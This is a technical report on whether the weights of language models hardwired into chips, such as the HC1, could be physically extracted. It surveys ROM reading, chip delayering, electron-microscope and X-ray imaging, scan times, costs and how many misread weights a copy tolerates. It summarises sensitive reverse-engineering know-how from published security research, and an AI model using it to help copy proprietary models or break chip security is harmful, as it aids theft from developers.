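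The data he read was still encrypted. The decryption circuit was elsewhere on the chip, and the design software had spread it among unrelated circuits, so his colleagues had to reconstruct the netlist of the entire processor to find it. They had nearly finished when he wrote the thesis, and he expected to have the decryption circuit within a month. The encryption also made his result harder to check, because correctly read encrypted data looks as random as data full of errors.

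### Software for reading ROMs

A person can read bits from a photograph of a chip and type them into a computer, but can't keep this up for long. *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* describes a program that Goodspeed wrote over a few months to do this work. It can read ROMs that store their bits in vias, in the shapes of the transistors, or in the chemical treatment of the silicon. In the last kind, the bits are invisible until the analyst stains the chip so that 1s and 0s differ in colour.

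The user draws lines along the rows and columns of the ROM, and the program looks for a bit wherever two lines cross. It measures the colour at each crossing and plots how many bits have each level of brightness. If the photograph is good, the plot has two humps, one for the 0s and one for the 1s, and the user sets a threshold between them. For example, if the dark bits cluster around 60 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the bright ones around 180, a threshold of 120 separates them.

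The program marks bits too close to the threshold for a person to recheck. It also checks that bits don't overlap and that all rows have the same length. These checks find possible errors without knowing what the ROM contains, but they can't find a bit that is clearly bright in the photograph for the wrong reason, such as a speck of dirt.

Some transistor-shape ROMs need a different measurement. If the laboratory has removed slightly too much material, the centre of a bit looks the same for a 0 and a 1, but one of the two values still has a dark border. For these ROMs, the program searches a thin strip across the bit and uses the darkest point. Software for reading 4-bit cells would need to compare 16 possible positions and pick the one with the via.

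A method that works on a small ROM can be too slow for a larger one. Goodspeed's first procedure for sorting the bits into rows took 20 minutes for 100,000 bits, and it slowed down sharply as the number grew. He replaced it with one that handles hundreds of thousands of bits almost instantly. Someone reading the HC1's billions of weights would have to take similar care over the speed of every step in the software.

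A second program, GatoROM, puts the bits in order. It can try many flips, rotations and other rearrangements, looking for one that produces output the user expects. For instance, the first instruction in a program often sets up a particular register, so the user can search for an arrangement that puts this instruction at the start. Goodspeed says that an earlier solver by John McMaster, on which he modelled his own, works for roughly half of the chips people try it on. For the rest, a person has to work out the order by studying the layout.

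It's possible to read the bits in a ROM without finding out what they mean. Shirriff's *Two dies in one package* examines an IBM ROM from 1971 that holds 1,024 18-bit words on each of two pieces of silicon. The transistors that represent the bits look like small ovals under an optical microscope. Each group of eight data bits has a ninth bit that makes the number of 1s odd. Shirriff checked some of the groups and they followed this rule, so he had presumably read them correctly. But he couldn't tell which output came first, and he was guessing that an oval meant 1 rather than 0. He had heard that the chip came from a printer, but he never found out what the data was for.

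### Recovering a cipher from its gates

A chip with fixed logic has no grid of cells to read, so the analyst must reconstruct the circuit. The best comparison is the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip for travel cards and door passes. More than a billion had been sold by 2008, and the manufacturer, NXP, had kept the chip's cipher (its method of encrypting messages) secret for 14 years. No software version was known to exist, so anyone who wanted the cipher had to get it from the hardware.

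In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans and colleagues describe how they reverse-engineered a chip with cheap equipment. The chip measures about one square millimetre and has six layers. They polished the layers away with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion, and photographed them through an ordinary optical microscope. They couldn't stop the chip from tilting slightly, so each set of pictures showed parts of several layers. They therefore took several sets and used software to assemble each layer from the usable parts.

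Next, the team had to recognise the gates. The chip has several thousand of them but only about 70 types. The team found one example of each type, and their software searched the pictures for more copies, including rotated and mirrored ones. It looked for the largest types first, because a large gate can contain something that looks like a smaller one. Searching the whole chip took less than ten minutes. The team then worked out what each type does and labelled it by hand.

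The team reconstructed only part of the chip. They knew that the cipher had to include a register of at least 48 bits and a number of XOR gates, which are common in ciphers, and they found both in one corner of the chip. The cipher is about as big as 400 simple gates. The team traced its wires largely by hand and made a fair number of mistakes. They say they found them all by checking the work more than once and by testing whether parts of the circuit had the statistical properties that a cipher should have.

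Nohl and colleagues later wrote scripts to trace the wires automatically, and compared the results with their own tracing. The scripts got over 95% of the metal connections right, and the remaining errors were easy to spot by laying the result over the photograph. The researchers call this figure preliminary because they had tested the scripts on only one chip.

The circuit didn't show the order in which the secret key and the card's identity number enter the cipher. To find out, the team changed both numbers a few bits at a time and looked for combinations that a card still accepted. The pattern of these combinations revealed the order and confirmed the structure of the register they had found in the photographs. As with the AMD processor, a working sample supplied information that the team couldn't get, or hadn't tried to get, from the pictures.

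An accuracy of 95% is good enough for 400 gates, since a person can find the remaining errors. It would be far too low for the fixed-logic design that Li proposed, which has 243 gates per weight. Even counting only one connection per gate, a 5% error rate would leave about 12 wrong connections per weight. Software has presumably improved since 2008, but an analyst would need far greater accuracy to read a model from fixed logic than from a ROM, because one wrong connection in fixed logic can spoil a whole sum, while a misread via in a ROM usually spoils only one value.

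### Secrets with no visible pattern

Mask ROM is unusual among memories because it stores data in the shape of the chip's physical structures. Flash memory, by contrast, stores a bit as electric charge on an isolated piece of the transistor called a floating gate. Charged and uncharged cells have the same wires and vias, so they look the same in ordinary photographs of the layers.

An SEM can still read flash if the analyst prepares the chip correctly. In *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods (2016) removed material from the back of the chip until they reached the thin insulating layer beneath the floating gates. The charge on a gate affects how bright it looks under the electron beam, so cells storing different bits look different. The microscope took the images without an operator, and standard image processing turned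 them into data. The team argue that the same process could read a full memory automatically.

A related paper, *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM*, uses this technique to measure how much charge remains on each gate. It reports that the technique is at least 100 times as fast as the leading alternative, which scans a physical probe across the chip.

Analysts have to prepare flash more gently than mask ROM, because preparation can disturb the stored charge that holds the data. Slides from the Flash Memory Summit (2009), an industry conference, rule out plasma etching for chips with floating gates. Koppe and colleagues could use plasma etching on the AMD processor because its vias don't depend on stored charge.

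An antifuse stores a bit in a very thin layer of insulation inside a transistor. To write a 1, for example, the chip applies enough voltage to break through the insulation, which leaves microscopic, permanent damage. The chip reads the bit by checking whether current leaks through. Manufacturers can write different data to each chip after it leaves the production line, so antifuses are useful for storing secret keys. Antifuse bits are harder to photograph than vias, but entrants in a public security challenge run by Raspberry Pi read them from the company's RP2350 microcontroller. Raspberry Pi published the results in 2025.

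Radical Notion's *CWE-1278*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, also describes secrets as easier to extract from mask ROM than from memory that the owner can write once. Hardwired AI chips keep their weights in mask ROM, so the weights are easier to extract than they would be from write-once memory, unless the designers take steps to hide the pattern.

### From kilobytes of code to gigabytes of weights

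The table compares the cases in which the secret had a visible physical form.

| Chip | Form of the secret | Amount | How the analyst found the order or missing details | Effort and accuracy, where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Sempron 3100+, 130 nm (Koppe and colleagues; Kollenda and colleagues) | Via to the left or right bit line | Three blocks of 30 kB | Compared the photographs with a working processor | Dust made some areas unreadable |
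| Unnamed secure chip (Lanieri) | Metal present or missing in M1 | About 209 kB, still encrypted | Simulated the address circuit | Under three months, about €30,000 |
| Mifare Classic (Nohl and colleagues) | Logic gates and wires | About 400 gates | Tested which altered keys a card accepted | Scripts traced over 95% of metal connections correctly |
| Various microcontrollers (Goodspeed) | Vias, transistor shapes or treated silicon | Up to hundreds of thousands of bits | Tried likely arrangements by software | A few months to write the software |
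| IBM ROM, 1971 (Shirriff) | Transistor present or missing | 18,432 bits on each piece of silicon | Left the order unresolved | The groups he checked had the expected parity |

A ROM full of weights would suit these methods well in some respects. It is a regular array, so software can easily locate each value, and the values are visible once the analyst has exposed the right layer. An analyst can also combine images of several identical chips, much as Nohl and colleagues did with their tilted chips. This helps because a dust particle that hides a few thousand weights on one HC1 is unlikely to land in the same place on another.

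To work out the ordering on the HC1, an analyst could also use the billions of published Llama weights, after allowing for Taalas's rounding, whereas Kollenda and colleagues had only 54 known pairs for the AMD processor. For a secret model on an unfamiliar design, the analyst could trace the wiring as Lanieri did.

Testing individual values would be harder. The Bochum team could make a processor run one triad and see what it did. A customer with a hardwired chip can normally only give it text and receive text back, and a single weight has almost no effect on the output. The analyst could still run the finished copy beside the original and compare their answers. This would expose a serious mistake, such as a wrong order, but not its location.

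The amount of data differs much more. The HC1 holds 3 to 6 GB of weights, about 14,000 to 29,000 times as much data as Lanieri's ROM. If each weight has its own cell, the HC1 has about 4,800 times as many cells. The work need not grow by the same factor, because an analyst has to understand the address circuit and write the software only once. Imaging and error correction do grow with the array, and the published cases include little detail about either. None of the ROM projects reported a rate of misread bits that could be applied to billions of cells.

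The chip's area is also a problem. Koppe and colleagues needed to keep only a small region of the processor flat, but the weights probably cover much of the HC1's 815 square millimetres. An analyst would have to expose the same layers evenly over that whole area, or divide it into regions and prepare a different sample for each.

These chips are also much older than the HC1. The Bochum team chose a 130 nm processor because its large features made the work easier, but still had trouble with dust and unreadable bits. The HC1 has thinner layers and smaller, more closely spaced vias, so success at 130 nm does not show that the same methods would work on it.

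## Does the method work on chips made at 5 to 7 nanometres?

Electron microscopes can image wires as small as those on a 5 to 7 nm chip, so in principle the method should work on the HC1 and similar chips. Exposing a layer evenly over several square centimetres is harder, and no one is publicly known to have done it on 5 to 7 nm chips. Governments and chip companies can probably do more than academic researchers have published, but there is little public evidence of how much more.

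### What researchers have published

Most published work deals with much older chips. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, 87 of them about physical chips. Apart from studies of very old chips, 40 of these papers name the process node and 39 do not. Most of the named nodes are between 180 nm and 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010.

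Only four papers study chips with FinFETs, transistors whose current flows through a thin upright fin of silicon. Manufacturers adopted FinFETs around 2012, at about 22 nm, and chips made at 5 to 7 nm also use them. None of the papers studies GAAFETs, a newer type in which the gate (the part that switches the transistor) surrounds the current's path on all sides. That gap doesn't matter for the HC1, but it would matter for a hardwired chip made with the newest processes.

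The record may understate how well the method works on newer chips. Some of the 39 papers that don't specify a node could be about newer chips. Karadağ and colleagues also left out dissertations, technical reports and papers that don't mainly deal with recovering or analysing netlists, so they could easily have excluded a paper on reading a ROM. Recovering a netlist requires imaging the transistors, which are among the smallest features on the chip, so it is harder than reading only the weights from a few metal layers.

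Fixed logic offers no such shortcut, because the analyst needs the whole netlist. For a fixed-logic chip at 5 nm, the four FinFET papers are the relevant record, and it is a thin one. (The design that Li proposed is for 28 nm, which is within the range that researchers have covered.)

Anyone starting from the published work would also have to rebuild much of it. The 187 papers come with 30 sets of software, images or other materials, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven papers. All 20 of the software tools they obtained ran, but the original researchers had often not released the chip images or other data needed to repeat the tests.

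### Why newer chips are harder to read

The first difficulty is delayering. Newer chips have thinner layers, so they tolerate less unevenness when material is removed. Where the process removes too much, it eats into the next layer. An extra 50 nm is a small error if that layer is 500 nm thick, but it destroys a layer that is 50 nm thick. Where the process removes too little, it leaves residue, which changes the brightness of the image and distorts shapes. The residue can also collect electric charge from the microscope's beam, which makes the image worse.

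The analyst must also carefully adjust the microscope beam's voltage and how long it stays on each point. The best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip. Thin, rough or closely spaced wires may still be hard to tell apart. Perfect results require several samples of a chip, according to Karadağ and colleagues, partly because no one can put back a layer removed by mistake, but a capable state would have enough samples.

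Software that finds wires and vias in one set of images often does badly on another, because materials and shapes differ between process nodes and the images differ in brightness, contrast and noise. Researchers therefore have to adjust or retrain their software for each new chip. Training usually requires images in which the wires and vias are already marked, and marking them by hand is slow. Laboratories rarely publish real chip images, often because the designs belong to someone else, so some teams generate artificial ones from design files. Karadağ and colleagues still consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and expect that people will have to correct the results.

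This problem should be smaller for a hardwired AI chip. The software only has to recognise a few repeated shapes, and it could be trained and tested on the HC1, using the published Llama weights as the correct answers. It should then need little change to read a secret model from a chip with the same base design, made in the same factory. This is an inference, and no one has reported trying it.

Researchers often report how accurately the software labels pixels, but Karadağ and colleagues warn that this doesn't fully show whether the recovered circuit is right. The software can mislabel dozens of pixels along the edge of a via without changing the bit, while a few wrong pixels between two wires can make them look connected. For a weight array, the useful score is the share of cells misread, and no one seems to have published that figure for a 5 to 7 nm chip.

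### Are the weights too small to see?

Engineers describe the size of a chip's wiring by its pitch, the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next. If the wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, each wire is roughly half the pitch wide.

In the 5 nm design by Liu and colleagues, the upper layers that hold the weights have a half-pitch of about 40 to 45 nm. The layers that need extreme ultraviolet light have a half-pitch as small as 13 nm. These figures are limits of the printing equipment, not measurements of the finished wires, so the wires that carry the weights could be wider than 45 nm.

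A scanning electron microscope has a resolution of a few nanometres, according to EPFL's chip-imaging press release *X-ray world record*. At 4 nm per pixel, a 40 nm wire would be ten pixels wide, and a 13 nm wire would be about three. The wires that encode the weights in Liu and colleagues' design should therefore be fairly easy to see.

The HC1 is harder to assess because Taalas hasn't said which two layers hold its weights. In the worst case, they would be in the finest wiring the factory can make. TSMC's N6 process keeps the design rules of its 7 nm process, whose finest wires have a pitch of about 40 nm, so each is about 20 nm wide. At 4 nm per pixel, a wire would be about five pixels wide, which leaves less margin but is still visible.

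The same limit applies to the 16 positions that a four-bit cell might have. If the 16 wires run side by side on one layer, they need at least 16 × 40 = 640 nm. The HC1 has room for about 0.1 square micrometres per weight, so each cell would be a strip 640 nm long and at most 160 nm wide. This layout is a guess about how Taalas might do it, but even in one this cramped, neighbouring positions would be 40 nm apart. To mistake one position for the next, the analyst would have to misplace the via by 40 nm, which is about ten times the microscope's resolution.

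Limited resolution therefore probably won't protect the weights. But an SEM images only the surface, so the analyst has to expose the right layer first. Fyrbiak and colleagues say that a layer is hard to keep flat when it is very wide compared with its thickness, and that a single scratch from dust can ruin a sample. They recommend concentrating on the region of interest, which worked well for the AMD microcode ROM.

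Reading the weights from a hardwired chip would require exposing a thin layer over a large area. In Liu and colleagues' design, the weight array covers 573 of the chip's 827 square millimetres, equivalent to a square 24 mm on a side. If the layer to expose is 100 nm thick, then enlarged a thousand times, the array would be 24 metres wide and the layer about as thick as a sheet of paper. The analyst would have to grind down to that layer across the whole array without going through it, or use a different sample for each part.

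Delayering is also easier when the weights are high in the stack, because the analyst removes fewer layers than they would to reach the transistors, so less unevenness builds up.

### Imaging a chip without removing its layers

X-rays can pass through the whole stack of wiring, so they could image a chip without delayering it. In 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland published a three-dimensional image, at 4 nm resolution, of individual transistors and the wires between them in part of a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the chip as an AMD Ryzen processor made with TSMC's 7 nm process. The HC1's N6 process is a close relative of that one, so this result is good evidence that X-rays could also resolve the HC1's structures.

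No X-ray lens can focus finely enough for such an image, so the team used a technique called ptychography. They moved the sample through an X-ray beam in small steps, so each illuminated spot overlapped with its neighbours. At each step, a detector recorded the pattern of scattered X-rays. Software then computed the image of the sample that would produce all those patterns, using the overlaps to check the patterns against one another. The team turned the sample to repeat the scan from many angles, and the software combined the results into a 3D image, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

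The same group had reached 15 nm in 2017 and then improved by only a nanometre or two for several years. According to EPFL, they eventually noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns, which meant the beam was wobbling. Short exposures capture too little light to be useful on their own, so the team used a faster detector to take many at each step, grouped those in which the beam had been in the same place, and added up each group.

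Higher resolution also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp. This depth shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 15 nm to 4 nm makes it about 14 times shallower. This is a problem because an analyst needs to see the whole stack of wiring in one image. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) describe adapting a method from optical imaging to extend the depth at least tenfold.

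The X-ray imaging left the sample intact, but the team first had to cut the sample out of the chip with a focused ion beam. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. At the HC1's average density, a piece of that size would contain at most about 200 weights.

### A sharp image of a small area

Scanning that sample took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The X-rays came from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a large machine that produces very bright X-rays from circulating electrons). Upgrading the synchrotron could in theory reduce the time to about an hour, but the HC1 has about 40 million times the sample's area.

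An analyst may not need such a sharp image, and a coarser one takes much less time. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) explains that the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises with the fourth power of the fineness of the detail. If a resolution of 16 nm were enough to find 40 nm wires, the scan would need 4⁴ = 256 times fewer photons than at 4 nm. It wouldn't necessarily be 256 times faster, because moving the sample and reading the detector also take time.

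*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reduced this overhead by keeping the sample moving during the scan. The team imaged a 20-micrometre cube in less than three hours, presumably at a coarser resolution than 4 nm. They also scanned flat images at up to 273 square micrometres a second. At that speed, scanning an area the size of the HC1 would take about five weeks. But a flat X-ray image shows all the chip's layers overlapping, and separating them requires scans from many angles.

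Levine and colleagues at NIST and Sandia, two American government laboratories, built an instrument that doesn't need a synchrotron. An electron microscope fires its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the chip. The platinum gives off X-rays, which pass through the wiring to a detector. The team used the instrument to image three metal layers of a chip made with a 130 nm process, with features as small as 160 nm.

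The table compares these scans. The figures in its last column are calculated from the HC1's average density and don't show whether the instrument could read the weights.

| Scan | Area covered | Time | HC1 weights in an equal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm scan at the Swiss Light Source (Physics Today) | Under 20 square micrometres | 40 hours | Up to 200 |
| Fast synchrotron scan (Batey and colleagues) | 400 square micrometres | Under 3 hours | About 4,000 |
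| Tabletop instrument (Levine and colleagues) | 100 square micrometres | 20 days | About 1,000 |

The tabletop instrument is far from able to read a modern chip. Going from 160 nm features to the 20 nm wires of a 7 nm process would take 8⁴ = 4,096 times as many photons for the same volume. The X-ray source would also have to be eight times smaller. Levine and colleagues say its output falls at least with the square of its size, so it would be at least 64 times weaker. Better detectors can make up only part of the shortfall. The team describes one with four times as many working pixels and another with twelve times as many.

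Unlike in most chip imaging, they could compare the result with the chip's original design file. The wiring matched and the vias were in the right places, but some neighbouring vias had merged in the image. The software assumes that materials don't alternate rapidly from one point to the next, but in a row of vias they do. Anyone using such software to read weights from vias would need to change this assumption, or the software would smooth away some of the data.

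Laboratory instruments are getting faster. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) reports that scanning one region of a chip took about 240 hours with an earlier detector, which the researchers replaced to speed up scanning. They still expect synchrotrons to remain faster and sharper. Commercial X-ray scanners for chips typically resolve only features of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, which are at least as large as a whole HC1 cell.

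Other recent work has focused on the software that turns the patterns into images. *BeST* (2026) tested a new reconstruction method on a commercial 40 nm microcontroller. The researchers thinned the chip from the back, then scanned a small region at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg.

Aidukas and colleagues say that X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They hope to speed them up by using the fact that chips are made of flat layers, which would reduce the data the software needs to reconstruct the chip's structure. For now, X-rays would be most useful for studying a small part of a hardwired chip in detail. This could show an analyst which layers hold the weights and how a cell connects to the wiring around it, before the analyst begins removing layers from other samples.

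### What governments and companies may be able to do

Academic papers are a poor guide to what a capable state can do. Karadağ and colleagues note that reverse engineering modern chips takes skilled staff and equipment worth millions of dollars, and that most practical use is in national security and in checking supply chains. The organisations involved have reasons not to publish. Of the papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10% came with public software or data, compared with 7% of those with industry affiliations and 19% of the rest. These figures measure openness rather than skill, but they make the lack of a published result at 5 nm weak evidence that no one has achieved one.

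Chip manufacturers also have to look inside their newest products to find faults. They want an answer within about a day, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*. For the finest detail, they use an ion beam to cut away a small region slice by slice and photograph each new surface with an SEM. In another method, described by Intel engineer Baohua Niu and cited by Tom's Hardware, engineers first narrow down where the fault is. They then cut the chip there and examine a very thin slice in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the material. Niu says this microscope resolves detail four or five times finer than the best X-ray images.

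Companies that make 5 to 7 nm chips can therefore see their smallest features, and a state with such companies has people who know how to prepare the samples. But engineers looking for a fault have the design and only need to examine the place where something went wrong, whereas someone extracting a model has to read every cell in the array, which is much harder. Fyrbiak and colleagues also mention companies that reverse engineer chips on demand, so a government may be able to buy some of the expertise it lacks.

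Governments have reasons to build their own equipment even when better machines exist elsewhere. Levine and colleagues say that laboratory instruments meet the security requirements of governments and companies better than synchrotrons do, and that synchrotrons will always be scarce. A state that wanted to keep an extraction secret would probably not use a shared research facility, though it might have its own synchrotron.

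In the mid-2010s, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). It aimed to develop a tool that could image every layer of a 10 nm chip, over an area of one square centimetre, in less than 25 days. This suggests that the agencies could not yet do so that quickly but thought it was possible. No public result appears to show that RAVEN reached its target, though a success might well have been kept secret. The HC1 has about eight times the area that RAVEN aimed to cover and somewhat finer wiring, but a state with enough samples and machines could work on several parts of it at once.

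## How long would billions of weights take to read, and how many errors could a copy bear?

A single electron microscope would probably need weeks or months to photograph the layers that hold the HC1's weights, and a capable state could split the work among many microscopes. The copied model would still work if a small share of its weights were slightly wrong. How small that share must be depends on the kind of error, and no one has published a figure for a chip like the HC1. Scan times for the HC1 are also unpublished, so the times and costs can only be estimated.

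### Photographing one HC1

A scanning electron microscope holds its beam on one spot, measures the electrons that come back, and moves to the next spot. Each spot becomes a pixel, so the scan time is the number of pixels multiplied by the dwell time, which is the time the beam spends on each spot.

The HC1 covers 815 square millimetres. At 10 nm per pixel side, an image of one layer would contain about 8.2 trillion pixels. One beam spending 100 nanoseconds on each pixel would need about 9.4 days to image it. Each weight occupies at most about 0.1 square micrometres, or about 1,000 pixels.

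The assumed dwell time of 100 nanoseconds is probably optimistic. *Secondary Electron Count Imaging in SEM* (2021) describes scans with dwell times of 440 nanoseconds and 28 microseconds, and *How should a fixed budget of dwell time be spent* (2018) uses 10 microseconds in a worked example. Neither paper is about chips, but they suggest how microscopes are run in practice. The table gives the estimated time for one beam to scan one layer of the HC1.

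| Dwell time | 20 nm pixels | 10 nm pixels | 4 nm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds (assumed) | 2.4 days | 9.4 days | 59 days |
| 440 nanoseconds | 10 days | 42 days | 260 days |
| 10 microseconds | 236 days | 2.6 years | 16 years |

The right pixel size depends on which layers hold the weights. At 10 nm per pixel, the HC1's finest wires would be only two pixels across, so the analyst might need 4 nm pixels. Higher layers would allow larger pixels.

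*EVHA* (2022), an overview of chip inspection by microscope, notes that a longer dwell time gives a cleaner image. But metal is fairly easy to image. Karadağ and colleagues say that analysts prefer to photograph metal layers with a detector for backscattered electrons, which makes metal stand out from the insulation around it. An analyst could presumably use a dwell time closer to 440 nanoseconds than to 10 microseconds, so 42 days per layer is a reasonable estimate, or 83 days for the two layers that Taalas changes for each model.

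The 42-day estimate leaves out several overheads. If neighbouring pictures overlap by 20% in both directions, each one adds new coverage equal to only 64% of its area, and the time rises to 65 days. Moving the sample, refocusing the microscope and removing the chip's layers also take time.

Ten microscopes could scan different parts of the chip at once and finish both layers in just over a week. Manufacturers also sell microscopes with dozens of parallel beams. One with 60 beams, each as fast as a single-beam microscope, could scan a layer in less than a day.

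At the target speed of the American RAVEN programme, imaging every layer of a chip the size of the HC1 would take about 200 days, the same order of magnitude as 83 days for two layers.

Storing the images would be easy. At one byte per pixel, the images of one layer would take up about 8 terabytes with 10 nm pixels, which fits on one large hard disk, or 51 terabytes with 4 nm pixels.

### Fifty chips instead of one

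A model with a trillion weights would need 50 different chips if each held 20 billion, as Taalas expects of its next generation. If each chip is as large as the HC1 and also keeps its weights in two layers, scanning one sample of each would take about 4,150 days with a single beam, or more than 11 years. Twenty microscopes could do it in about seven months.

These chips would hold 2.5 times as many weights in the same area, so the analyst might need smaller pixels. With 4 nm pixels, the scan would take about six times as long, and the state would need over 100 microscopes to finish in the same seven months. This would be a big project, but no single step would take longer than it would for one chip.

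The wiring design by Liu and colleagues would take more scanning for each weight. Its 120 billion weights are in four layers on 16 chips, and the weight arrays cover about 9,200 square millimetres in total. At 10 nm per pixel and 440 nanoseconds per pixel, one beam would need about five years to scan all four layers. The wires may be wide enough for 20 nm pixels, which would reduce this to about 15 months.

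### Would it really cost only $50,000?

Li puts the cost of extracting a model from a hardwired chip at over $50,000, compared with $2,000 for copying one from an ordinary computer. The $50,000 figure doesn't fit the paper's other estimates. Li lists equipment worth $500,000 to $2 million, or a laboratory that rents for $5,000 to $10,000 a day, and expects the work to take three to six months for a 28 nm chip. At those rates, $50,000 pays for five to ten days in the laboratory. Three months at the lower rate costs about $450,000, and six months at the higher rate costs about $1.8 million, before paying any specialists.

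The $2,000 figure is also rough. A chart in the paper gives $1,000, and the text says that the equipment for copying a model in software costs nothing. Li's claim that hardwiring makes extraction 25 times as expensive comes from dividing one rough number by another.

Li puts the cost of physical reverse engineering at "over $50,000" and cites a 2011 conference paper by Torrance and James as documenting that cost for cryptographic chips. Any such figure would be for a much smaller job, years before anyone proposed hardwiring a language model. Lanieri estimates that reading a 209 kB ROM would cost €30,000. TinyLlama, Li's smallest example, takes up about 550 megabytes at four bits per weight, which is 2,600 times as much data. Li's figure is literally true, but it is probably too low by a factor of ten or more.

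Li thinks the extra cost would deter people from copying models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends further protection for models that cost over $50 million. A government considering copying a supplier's best model would be dealing with one in the more expensive group. It might also already own the equipment, in which case only its additional spending would matter.

Much of that is the first-time cost of learning to expose the layers, decoding the cells and writing the software. Twenty specialists at $200,000 a year each would cost $8 million over two years, although the team size and schedule are guesses. Most of this work would carry over to the next model on the same base design.

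Most of the cost of each further model is microscope time. If the team reads three samples of every chip to reduce errors, an HC1-sized chip would take about 250 microscope-days at 42 days per layer. At Li's rental rates, that would cost $1.2 million to $2.5 million. The model with a trillion weights would cost 50 times as much, or $62 million to $125 million. A state with its own microscopes would pay less. A $2 million machine that lasts five years costs about $1,100 a day, so the machine time for all 50 chips would cost about $14 million, plus staff and maintenance.

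Both figures are far below the billions of dollars that The Next Platform gives for training a model. They could easily be wrong by a factor of five, especially if the chips need smaller pixels. Even so, the cost would not stop a government that badly wanted the model.

Checking many cells by hand could become a bottleneck. If the software were unsure about 0.1% of the HC1's weights and a person took two seconds to check each one, the checking would take about 4,400 hours, or two and a half working years. At the same rate, a trillion weights would take about 300 person-years. The analyst would have to let software settle nearly all the doubtful cells or leave some of them wrong.

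### How many misread weights can a model tolerate?

A language model tolerates errors better than a cipher key, which is useless with one wrong bit because the decrypted message comes out as noise. Each number the model computes is a sum of thousands of products, and one slightly wrong weight changes one of those products slightly.

A copy can bear only so many errors, though. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, flipped random bits in ten language models with eight-bit weights. At all the error rates they tested, from 1% of the bits (which affects about 8% of the weights) upward, every unprotected model did no better than chance on multiple-choice tests. The models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, also rose enormously. It is normally 7.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, but unprotected models of about that size reached between 100 and 100,000.

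Most of this damage comes from the high-order bits. In an eight-bit whole number, the lowest bit is worth 1 and the highest is worth 128, so flipping the highest bit moves the weight by half its range. Rahaman and colleagues also tested a scheme that corrects only the top four bits of each weight in the layers with errors; those layers held about 40% of the weights. With 6% of the bits flipped, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity stayed at 7.95, so the errors left in the lower bits did almost no harm. At the same rate, however, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 68.5% to 57.6%. The team attribute such losses to the scheme's check data, some of which they had stored among the damaged weights.

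The size of each error therefore matters as well as the number of errors. This could help someone reading the HC1. If each of its cells does connect to one of 16 wires, the most likely mistake is to pick a wire next to the right one. If the designers also placed the wires in numerical order, that mistake would change the weight by only one step.

Misreading a small share of the weights by one step adds little to the error already caused by rounding. When a developer rounds weights to whole steps, each error falls between minus half a step and plus half a step, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the analyst then misreads 1% of the weights by one step each, this adds 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to the average squared error, or 12% of the amount due to rounding.

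If a misread weight were instead equally likely to take any of the other 15 values, and the 16 values were evenly spaced and equally common, its average squared error would be about 45. Misreading 1% of the weights would then add about 0.45 to the average across all weights, more than five times the rounding error. To bring this down to 16% of the rounding error, the analyst would have to misread no more than about 0.03% of the weights. This is a rough target because it treats all weights as equally important, which they aren't.

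Models with fewer bits per weight seem to tolerate a higher rate of bit errors. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) reports tests on models with one-bit weights. In one of them, accuracy began to fall only when more than 5% of the weight bits were wrong, or more than 2% if the model used eight-bit numbers for its intermediate results. But these models classify text, which is easier than writing it, and their developers designed them for one-bit weights.

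*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports the closest test to the 0.03% target. It flipped a random 0.03% of the bits in OPT-125M, a language model with eight-bit weights, in each of 500 trials. Most of the damaged models worked almost normally, but 26 (5.2%) had a perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. An analyst with a similar error rate would therefore probably get a working copy, with a small risk of a very bad one. The comparison isn't exact, because flipping 0.03% of the bits changes about 0.24% of the weights, and OPT-125M has only 125 million weights.

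No one seems to have published the most relevant test, which is to simulate random cell misreads in a three- or four-bit language model and measure how well it still works. The test would be cheap because it needs a published model but no chip.

### A few weights matter much more than the rest

In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that some language models depend heavily on a handful of individual weights, which they called super weights. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) describes them as common to many models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in several models, but found that setting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it to zero did no harm. A weight's size alone therefore does not show whether it is a super weight.

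*SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that can ruin a language model by changing a single well-chosen bit. Larger models don't necessarily have more or fewer of these critical bits.

However, an attacker searches for the most damaging bit, while misreads are mostly random. Suppose a model has ten super weights. If the analyst misreads 1% of the weights at random, the chance of getting at least one of those ten wrong is about 10%. At 0.03%, the chance is about 0.3%. If a model has thousands of critical bits, at least one will probably be wrong even at 0.03%, which may be what happened in the 26 bad trials with OPT-125M.

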